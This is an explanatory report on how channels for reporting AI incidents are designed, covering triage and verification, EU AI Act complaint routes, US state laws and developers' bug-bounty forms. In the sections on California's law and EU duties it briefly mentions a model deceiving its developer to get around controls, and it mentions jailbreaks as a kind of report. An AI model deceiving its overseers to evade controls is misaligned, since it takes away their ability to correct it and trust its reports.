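# How intake channels for AI incident and safety reports are designed

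## What is an intake channel, and what happens to a report inside it?

An intake channel is the form, mailbox, hotline or office through which an organisation receives reports, together with the procedure its staff follow up to a first decision on each one. For AI, these organisations are mainly regulators and AI developers. The reports concern systems that have caused harm, nearly caused it, or are being built or run unsafely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the term "adverse event reporting" for collecting such reports, whether mandatory or voluntary. Transport and workplace safety bodies call it "incident reporting".

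Intake channels are needed partly because testing has limits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release cannot anticipate every attack, every unplanned use or every behaviour that emerges only once people are using a system. Automated monitoring catches some of what testing misses, but the paper cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were failures in running services, which monitors can usually measure. A fluent but wrong answer to a medical question is much harder to detect automatically, so the share of such errors that depends on a person to report them is probably higher.

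### One report from start to finish

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the chatbot in a health app whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot wrongly tells him the two are safe together, when the combination can cause serious bleeding. His pharmacist stops him at the counter, so he comes to no harm, but he is annoyed enough to report the chatbot's answer. Safety specialists call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The app belongs to a small company, which pays a large developer to use its language model.

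Submission comes first, and the man alone decides whether to report and to whom. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If he does what most people do, he writes to the app company, and neither the developer nor a regulator hears of it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that even many researchers who look for faults in AI systems did not know about the channels that the developers OpenAI and Anthropic run.

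The sender should then get an acknowledgement, perhaps an automatic e-mail with a case number. Whoever set up the mailbox decided whether one goes out. Without a case number, the sender can't ask later what became of the report. If the report lands in a spam folder and no acknowledgement is expected, neither side has any reason to notice.

Intake staff read the report first and check whether it is in scope, meaning that it describes the kind of event the channel exists to handle. The warfarin report may be most likely to be rejected at this stage. The EU AI Act obliges companies to report a "serious incident", a term that, as Sidhu and colleagues read it, covers harm that has happened but not near misses. Intake staff who applied that definition would close the man's report because nobody bled. A developer's channel might also mark a sound report like his "out of scope" because he sent it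 to the wrong place. Google's vulnerability programme, according to Longpre and colleagues, accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) that Google defines, and Google directs complaints about content to other channels.

If the report survives, intake staff rate its severity as part of triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and importance before anyone has established whether they are true. The AI field has no standard severity scale, so two companies may rate the same report differently. The man's report gets a lower rating because he was unharmed, and a low-rated report can wait so long that nobody ever opens it. Harmless events can make up most of what a safety channel receives. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. The warfarin answer is serious because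 the model may be giving it to other people whose pharmacists are less alert, and one report cannot show whether that is happening.

Routing determines who handles a report next. Escalation means passing it to someone with more authority, expertise or power to investigate. In this example, a support worker at the app company would have to realise that the fault may lie in the developer's model, and then tell the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not share reports with anyone else by default, so the reporter has to notify every company affected. This reporter doesn't know which model the app runs, and so may not know which developer to notify. Some older fields avoid this problem with a single-point channel, which takes all reports of a given kind, regardless of who handles them afterwards. For example, staff at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center take reports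 of railroad accidents, ecological damage and other incidents, and forward each to the agency responsible.

Verification means checking whether the report is true. An engineer needs the exact wording of the question, the model version and how the user reached the model, because one model name can cover many variants. Most of the forms in the *FLARE-AI* survey collect only the name or leave the rest to free text. A language model's answers also vary from one try to the next, so an engineer who asks only once may get a correct warning and dismiss a true report as "could not reproduce".

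Confirming that the AI gave the bad answer doesn't explain why it did. Hospitals face the same difficulty. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) warns that a report seldom shows definitively why something went wrong. Its foreword adds that thorough investigations are less common than they should be, partly because there are too many reports.

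The decision belongs to someone with power over the product or the company, such as a manager at the developer or an official at a regulator. That person can order a correction, warn users, open a formal investigation or close the case. Even a report that everyone believes can lead to no action if none of them has the authority to act on it.

The last step is feedback to the reporter. An operator who skips it risks losing future reports more than the current one. Leape and Abookire (2005), in *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, argue that people need to see a useful response to keep reporting, and they consider the response system more important than the reporting system.

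### Four kinds of report

The man's message is a complaint from an affected person. He knows what the chatbot told him and what nearly followed, but not why it happened or whether it has happened to anyone else. He may hesitate to share his medical history with a stranger, and he may expect no reply. Complaints like his matter because the companies involved may be unable to see some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people. When companies can't see a harm, Sidhu and colleagues say, detection relies entirely on the people affected.

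An outside researcher might ask the same model about two hundred pairs of drugs, find a dozen dangerous answers, and file a flaw report. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone, or the system itself, to violate the system's safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. The researcher knows how to trigger the flaw but rarely knows how many users have run into it. Researchers fear legal trouble, and Longpre and colleagues call protection for those who act in good faith essential. Few of the forms they surveyed give guidance on evidence that a model produces child sexual abuse images, though merely possessing that evidence can be a crime.

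Developers who must report incidents by law have the most technical knowledge of any reporter and are the least willing to report. The EU AI Act gives them two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California gives them fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's rule covers "critical safety incidents", which include some cases where no harm has happened yet. One example is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The company holds the logs but may need weeks to understand them, so the European Commission's reporting template has companies give a likely cause at first and the root cause in a final report. Companies fear penalties, lawsuits and losing secrets to competitors. Wei and Heim note that firms expecting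 litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves less to report.

The fourth kind comes from a whistleblower, an insider such as an employee or contractor who reports wrongdoing or danger at the organisation they work for. An engineer at the app company might know that colleagues had asked for a check on drug interactions and that a manager dropped it to meet a launch date. The chat logs would not show this, and an outsider would have little chance of finding out. But the engineer fears losing their job and reputation. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their study because, they say, it often serves legal compliance and mostly gathers information that is not about incidents. Still, the engineer's fear is consistent with research they cite on individual reporters in general, which found that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason for silence and persists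 even in anonymous systems.

One fault in one model could lead to all four reports, and each would contain something the others lack. This happens to a small extent in aviation. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had already filed.

### Missed reports and false alarms

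Intake staff can make two kinds of mistakes. A missed report is a well-founded, serious report that they close or leave unread. A false alarm is a report that they escalate and that turns out to be unfounded or minor.

Escalating more reports reduces the number of serious ones missed but increases false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a channel receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 are well-founded and serious, and staff have only a few lines of text to judge by. If they escalate the 50 that look worst, they might catch 12 of the 20, with 8 missed reports and 38 false alarms. If they lower the threshold and escalate 200, they might catch 18, with 2 missed reports and 182 false alarms. They catch more only because they escalate more, as their judgement hasn't improved. And if investigators have time for 50 cases, each of the 200 gets a quarter of the attention, so they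 may miss some of the 18.

If every report came with the full conversation and the model version, the sound reports would be easier to pick out, and the worst-looking 50 might include 17 of the 20 sound ones. The channel would then miss fewer sound reports and escalate fewer unsound ones. Extra staff can also get more information by reading each report for longer and phoning the reporter, or they can work through all 200 escalated cases without neglecting any.

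Sidhu and colleagues expect the balance between sensitivity and the burden of alerts to get harder to maintain as AI systems grow. Longpre and colleagues describe this trade-off explicitly for their own reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI. They accept every kind of flaw and incident because a broad scope means fewer wrongly rejected reports, but this requires more structured questions. The forms they surveyed have between 7 and 53 fields, and people give up on long forms, so their tool requires only six fields, with up to thirty for those willing to fill them in. Counts of missed reports leave out people who abandon a form halfway, because they never submit a report.

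### Deference and independent checking

Suppose the warfarin report does reach a regulator. An official writes to the app company, whose safety team replies that it has looked into the matter and found an isolated error. The official then closes the file. This is deference, which means accepting another party's judgement of a report instead of examining the evidence oneself. An official with hundreds of files and no pharmacist to consult may have little choice.

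Independent checking means examining the concern with evidence and judgement that do not depend on the party the complaint is about or on an earlier reader's verdict. In this case, the official would get access to the same version of the model and have a pharmacist ask it the question fifty times in different wordings. The official would not show the pharmacist the company's reply or the first severity rating until the results were in.

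Wei and Heim recount that when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated suspected defects in cars, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same issues the agency had identified. An official who had accepted that manufacturer's denial would have closed a true report.

### Learning from failures or holding someone to account

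People build intake channels mainly for two purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means finding out how a failure happened so that it does not recur, at this company or any other. Leape and Abookire give the example of a hospital where someone connects an oxygen tube to an intravenous line by mistake. If the hospital considers only its own case, it may order staff to label all tubing, which is a weak remedy. If the case joins similar ones in a shared database, analysts may see that manufacturers should make connectors that cannot fit together. Accountability means holding someone responsible through corrective orders or penalties, partly so that others take more care.

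Wei and Heim say that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because the two purposes often require opposite designs. Learning depends on candour from the people closest to the failure, who are also the ones a penalty would fall on. If the developer's engineers expect a fine for reporting that their model mishandles warfarin, they will report less. WHO warns that punishing a nurse for an honest error will lead to more patient deaths, because frightened staff stop admitting mistakes. Accountability, however, requires a recipient with the power to compel and punish, and learning systems are designed to shield reporters from that power. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems.

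The reasoning is strong, but "rare" is less well supported than it sounds. They base it on two earlier works rather than their own count, which their classification could not have provided because it treats the two goals as mutually exclusive. They also classify one US aviation programme as a learning system even though regulatory action can follow its reports, so the line is less clear in practice. A protected learning system doesn't guarantee candour either. The US railways copied aviation's confidential scheme, with NASA again receiving the reports as a neutral agency, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined.

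Wei and Heim use seven dimensions to describe any incident reporting system, and the first is purpose. They drew the list from the literature on nine safety-critical industries in the United States.

| Dimension | What the designer settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the system is for | Learning; accountability |
| Actors | Who submits reports and who receives them | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments |
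| Type of incident | What sort of harm counts | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk materialisation | How close to harm events must have come | Hazard; situation (a hazard exposed to conditions in which it could do harm); near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Whether the law compels reporting | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Open (everyone who receives the information); confidential (a few trusted people); anonymous (only the reporter) |
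| Post-reporting actions | What the recipient does afterwards | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

The fourth row alone would determine whether the warfarin report counts. But the list, which runs from who submits a report to what happens afterwards, omits who reads it first, how long they have, and how much discretion the rules give them. Wei and Heim deliberately left out such operational details. Two channels could match on all seven dimensions and still treat the man's report quite differently, depending on who opened it.

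## Which channels have governments opened for AI reports?

By late 2026 the European Union and California had opened channels for reports about AI. New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring their own channels, and China had given the job of receiving complaints mostly to the companies that run AI services. These laws specify who reports and how quickly companies must do so. They give much less detail on what officials must do with a report, and hardly any require anyone in government to investigate.

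### Three ways to write to the EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act splits enforcement between national regulators, known as market surveillance authorities, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, so anyone with something to report needs to know which is responsible. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole charge of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) by the same company or corporate group that made the model. The second is AI inside the very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act. The trade publication PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* names Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google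 Search among these platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, and for some that would otherwise fall into the first group, such as AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure or the courts.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool has been open to insiders since November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or certain AI systems. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. The European Commission says the tool has a secure inbox where reporters can follow their case and answer officials' questions while staying anonymous. Officials who receive an unsigned letter about a faulty model can't ask the sender which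 version it was.

According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is the right body to handle the case. It gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. These deadlines commit the office to keeping the reporter informed, but not to investigating.

People who used the tool in its first eight months took a larger risk than those who use it now. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects whistleblowers against retaliation, has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Before then, insiders had to rely on the AI Office to keep their identity secret, unless their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

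The AI Office's complaint tool is open to far more people. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, mentions consumers, companies and public interest groups as possible users. But complainants must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach. The European Commission tells them not to use the form for breaches of national laws or other EU laws, or for complaints about the duties of model makers.

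A complaint about a system that the AI Office doesn't supervise is also out of scope. The AI Office will tell the sender so, but it may forward the complaint to the right national authority only if the sender has agreed in advance. Otherwise the sender has to find that authority and file again. This protects people who don't want their name shared, but some misdirected reports are lost as a result.

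The AI Office has full discretion over whether to pursue a complaint, even one sent to the right authority. Article 85 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*, requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance. The 2026 amendments add that the AI Office "may" use its powers after receiving one. These provisions give the person who complained no right to a decision on the merits.

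National authorities get better treatment. If one sends the AI Office a reasoned request about a company it supervises, the AI Office has four months to say that it intends to act or explain why it won't. A person with a strong case might therefore do better to persuade a national regulator to make the request. But the regulator needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, so it would first have to do some checking.

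The AI Office has the powers to check for itself. It can order a company to give access to an AI system and explain how it works, make the company keep its data, inspect premises and appoint independent experts. It can use many of these powers in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. How often it uses them will depend on staff. The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

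The newest of the three routes is for downstream providers, which are companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's general-purpose model. Article 89(2) allows them to complain about the model's maker. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, requires them to email a completed, signed form. In it, they must explain why they count as downstream providers and give officials enough information to assess the claim. The Commission commits to examining the complaints it receives and telling senders if their complaints are ineligible.

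These complaints may concern only Articles 53 to 55, which set out model makers' duties. All model makers must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on their models, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

A business that complains accuses its own supplier by name. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps personal data from these files for ten years after a case closes, and that the supplier can access the file to defend itself. PPC Land expects this to affect how often businesses use the channel, which is a guess, but a reasonable one for a small firm that depends on a single model.

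All three tools are designed for reporting illegal conduct. The EU has no form designed for people who saw an AI system do something dangerous but don't know whether the company broke a rule.

### Incident notices from companies

Companies have separate duties to report serious incidents, and they don't need to have broken any law for these to apply. The definition is in Article 3 of the Act, in the consolidated text that a law firm published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

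- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes this broader than it looks. If a scanner's software overlooks a tumour and a doctor relies on the result to send the patient home, the software has indirectly led to the resulting harm. Near misses don't count, because every item on the list is something that has already happened.

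Two articles of the Act impose duties based on this definition. Article 55 applies to makers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does so for companies that sign it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

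Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for purposes the Act treats as especially sensitive, such as hiring, or built into products such as lifts. Their providers normally report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. They must report within fifteen days of becoming aware of the incident, within ten if someone has died, and within two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

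Of all the official AI channels, this one comes closest to obliging the receiver to act, because the national authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of the notice. But the authority decides what is appropriate, and the article requires only the provider to investigate. Before it tells the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a company could fix the fault in good faith and leave outsiders no way to test its conclusions.

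The 2026 amendments add a separate route for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises. Providers of these systems file each report once, with the AI Office, which must promptly forward the information to the national authority where the provider is based.

The European Commission issued draft guidance on 26 September 2025 to help providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) with their upcoming duties under Article 73, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

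The duty's start date is less clear than its deadlines. The amendments did not change Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the duty seems to bind nobody. Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On that reading, a hiring tool that a company sells in November 2027 and barely changes afterwards might never come under the incident duty.

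For now, the AI Act effectively requires incident notices only from makers of the most capable models, under Article 55.

### Who can report the warfarin answer?

Suppose the man who asked his health app about warfarin, the small company that makes the app and the developer of its model are all in the EU. The man, an engineer at the developer and the head of the app company all know about the wrong answer.

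The man can complain under Article 85. Because the app and the model come from different companies, his complaint belongs with a national authority. If he uses the AI Office's tool, he will learn that it is the wrong office, and officials there will forward his complaint only if he has agreed to that. If he had asked the developer's own chatbot the same question, his complaint would have belonged with the AI Office.

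In both cases he has to describe a breach of the Act, and it isn't obvious that there was one. His grievance, that the answer could have killed him, is not in itself a ground for complaint. The Act's accuracy requirements are for high-risk systems, which his app may not be, and they don't apply yet. He would have a better case if the app had concealed that he was talking to a machine, because transparency rules are already in force.

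The developer's engineer can use the whistleblower tool without giving a name. It is less clear whether an engineer at the app company can use it. The Commission's page for the tool limits it to people connected with makers of general-purpose models or with AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The app company does not make such a model, and the AI Office does not supervise its health app. Yet the page for the complaint tool describes the whistleblower channel as open to eligible people connected with "AI providers or deployers", which could lead the engineer to think wrongly that a connection with any AI company is enough.

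The head of the app company can complain under Article 89(2), but only about a breach of the developer's obligations under Articles 53 to 55, such as never supplying the documentation that would have shown that its model was weak on drug interactions. A dangerous answer from the model is not enough by itself.

Nobody has to file an incident notice, because the man was not harmed. So if all three people work out where to report, the AI Office will have an anonymous report and a signed complaint about missing documents, and a national authority will have a complaint from a patient. Someone would have to compare the files to see that they concern the same fault.

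### California's portal

California's channel is simpler. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, often called SB 53, requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to run a reporting mechanism for developers and the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal, where both can submit reports confidentially. "Frontier" developers are those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that excludes companies such as the maker of the health app.

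The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the part of the statute on reporting. It names four items for every report:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

The list has no place for the reporter's name. It also omits the model version and the exact prompt, although the state could add questions about them to its form. The second item is hard for members of the public, who have to know the legal definition and argue that their case meets it.

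The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts even if it causes no harm.

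This leaves some odd gaps. If thieves copied a model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft in California, but would have five days to tell the EU's AI Office if it had signed the EU's code of practice. The warfarin answer would be out of scope even if the man had bled to death, unless it was part of a far larger incident.

California requires developers to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. If the incident poses imminent danger, they must also report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. A developer could therefore comply by calling the police on the first day and filing with the state office two weeks later.

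Under the statute, the office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public, so a member of the public has no assurance that anyone will read their report. These provisions require nothing beyond review, so staff don't have to question the developer, test the model or reach a finding.

The same distinction determines what gets published. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Reports from the public that nobody reviews will not be included, even in the totals. The statute also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists can't request them. Outsiders would therefore find it very hard to estimate how many reports the office misses. Some of this secrecy is justified because the reports may describe security weaknesses that others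 could exploit, but publishing the number of unread reports would not reveal those weaknesses.

The office and the state's Attorney General may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they must first weigh trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. An agency that received a report might investigate under its own powers, though the reporting provisions don't require the office or the Attorney General to pass reports on.

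The channel could also stop receiving reports from developers. The office may designate a federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then choose to follow that instead. The statute expressly allows for a federal rule that doesn't require developers to report to the state. If developers followed such a rule, the portal would still take reports from the public, which staff may leave unread.

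Large developers also use the same portal to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The summaries give the state a little background for interpreting incident reports, though they also come from the developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, its reporting mechanism is open to developers and the public and has the same four items as California's. The law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's fifteen days and calls the requirement a marked departure from the California law.

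The trigger for reporting also differs, which may matter more than the number of hours. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a company in New York must report when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once one definitely has. Under California's rule, a company that spends a month deciding whether a model deceived its engineers can argue that it hasn't discovered anything yet. New York's wording makes that argument harder, but officials there will get more early reports from companies that don't yet know what went wrong, and some will be false alarms.

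New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad authority to make and enforce rules. How closely its staff must examine a report may therefore depend on those rules. The office will also assess large developers and issue annual reports, according to the news outlet Government Technology. IRMI notes that the Act gives private individuals no right to sue, so someone whose report leads to no action can't sue the developer under it.

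The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The law gives the main role to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the agency must set up a mechanism for developers and the public to report incidents, again with a date, reasons and a short statement. Developers have 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this reporting among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028. A summary of the law by the technology vendor Carahsoft dates the state's first annual report on incidents to 1 January 2029, which is consistent with that start.

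In Illinois, unlike in California, developers report to the Attorney General as well as to the emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the bill's sponsor. This means a law enforcement office receives the reports directly. Large developers must also undergo independent audits, and both offices receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An official could compare an incident notice with that copy instead of relying only on the developer's word.

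California and Illinois have both chosen emergency agencies to receive reports. These agencies are used to taking urgent calls and bringing in the right responders, which suits an attack on a power grid. Working out why a model misled its developer is a different job that may take months. But California's portal is based at the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so its reports may at least reach people with technical training.

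### China's company complaint desks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public to set up an easily accessible way to complain. The companies must publish how they handle complaints and how long they take, deal with each complaint promptly, and tell the sender the result. The rules go further than California's or the EU's by entitling ordinary users to an answer, but that answer comes from the company they complained about.

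Users may also report to the authorities any service that breaks the rules. When providers discover illegal content, they must stop it, take steps such as retraining the model, and then report it to the authorities. In China, illegal content includes much political speech, but it would not clearly include a wrong answer about medicines.

### The channels side by side

| Channel | Who reports | What about | Time limit | Name required? | What the receiver must do | What is published |
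|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | Insiders at model makers, or at providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Breaches of the AI Act | None | No | Confirm in 7 working days; say in 14 whether it is competent; give feedback in 3 months (exceptionally 6) | No regular summary announced |
| EU complaint tool (Article 85) | Anyone | Breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | None | Yes | Take the complaint into account; say if it is out of scope | Formal decisions about a company, if a case gets that far |
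| EU downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | None | Yes, with signature | Examine the complaint; say if it is ineligible | No regular summary announced |
| EU model incidents (Article 55) | Makers of the most capable models (mandatory) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Yes | No specific step | No regular summary announced |
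| EU high-risk incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems (mandatory, in effect from December 2027) | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes | Take appropriate measures within 7 days | No regular summary announced |
| California | Frontier developers (mandatory); the public (voluntary) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Not among the four items | Review developers' reports; free to ignore the public's | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
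| New York (from January 2027) | Developers (mandatory); the public (voluntary) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Not among the four items | Provide the channel; further duties may follow in rules | Annual reports |
| Illinois (developers' duties from January 2028) | Developers (mandatory); the public (voluntary) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger | Not among the items listed | Provide the channel | Annual report, first due January 2029 |
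| China | Users, to the company or the authorities | Problems with generative AI services | None for users | Varies by company | The company must handle the complaint and reply | Each company's complaint procedure |

The time limits in the table all apply to companies, and the shortest is 24 hours. Officials face far fewer. The AI Office commits to reply to whistleblowers by certain dates, but only Article 73 commits an authority to act on the danger itself. A legislature may have good reason not to require an investigation of every report, because a small office would then spend its time on false alarms. It could instead let the receiver decline to act but require it to give reasons by a fixed date, as the EU already does when a national authority writes to the AI Office. None of these laws requires a regulator to do that for an ordinary member of the public.

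### A single entry point that leaves out AI

The European Commission has also proposed a "single-entry point" for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". A company would file once, and the system would send the information to each authority entitled to it.

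The plan is for cyber and data incidents. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* lists the EU laws whose reports the plan would include, and the AI Act is not among them. The listed laws cover cybersecurity at important organisations, personal data breaches, technology failures at financial firms, electronic identity services and the resilience of critical services. The Commission intends to add other sectors, such as electricity and aviation.

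The EU had apparently not adopted the plan by October 2026. In February officials were still working through the technical questions, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) records a workshop that month with more than 150 participants from the member states. The entry point belongs to the same package as the AI amendments that became law in July, but it is in a separate bill. The July regulation changes the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, and it doesn't create an entry point.

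Even if the plan passes, a company may have to report an AI incident more than once. Suppose intruders break into a developer's servers, copy customers' conversations and use the developer's most advanced model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer could report the break-in and the loss of personal data through the single entry point. It would still have to send the AI Office a separate notice under Article 55 about what the intruders did with the model.

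## Which channels do AI developers run, and who reads what arrives?

Usually only a model's developer can retrain it, so anyone who wants a fault fixed has good reason to write to the developer. Large developers run three kinds of channel. Ordinary users get a form or an e-mail address for reporting bad answers. Security researchers get a vulnerability programme, which sometimes pays a "bug bounty" for valid findings. Employees get a concern line, where they can report wrongdoing or danger inside the company, often anonymously.

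### Forms for users and researchers

OpenAI has separate forms for users and researchers. It runs the "Report Content" form itself, which Longpre and colleagues describe as an internal feedback form for output that breaks OpenAI's policies or isn't what people expect. Researchers report security flaws through a form hosted by Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, and Bugcrowd triages the reports.

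HackerOne, another bug-bounty company, manages Anthropic's vulnerability form under a similar arrangement. Anthropic also started a bounty for flaws in its models' safety measures. Longpre and colleagues list this bounty as invite-only, based on a 2024 announcement. Users can report safety issues and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) to an e-mail address in Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments. Google runs its own vulnerability form for AI products, and Microsoft has an AI bounty.

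Longpre and colleagues compared four of these forms on the same criteria.

| Form | Scope | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information collected | Anonymous reports? | Process for sharing reports? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Report Content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |
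| Anthropic, HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the twelve systems in the study, only OpenAI's user form has neither a process for sharing reports nor a way to publish them. People outside OpenAI are unlikely to learn of a report unless the user also complains elsewhere.

This could affect the researcher who tested two hundred pairs of drugs and found a dozen dangerous answers. OpenAI's bounty focuses on security flaws in ChatGPT and in the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. A wrong answer about warfarin is not obviously a security flaw, so Bugcrowd's staff could turn the report away under the rules. Longpre and colleagues say that bounties often exclude content problems and that companies redirect them to separate channels. If the researcher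 then used OpenAI's user form, the finding would no longer have a route to publication.

Bugcrowd's staff do not work on OpenAI's products, so they have no launch date of their own to protect. But they work for OpenAI and apply the scope it set, so their assessment of a report is not independent.

Bugcrowd's staff may also find AI flaws harder to judge than ordinary software bugs. Longpre and colleagues point out that there is no sharp line between an exploited model and an unexploited one. Users often can't see which version they are using, and a flaw may not be reproducible once the company has changed something. If OpenAI updated its model between the report and the test, Bugcrowd's staff could fail to reproduce a real flaw and have no way of knowing why.

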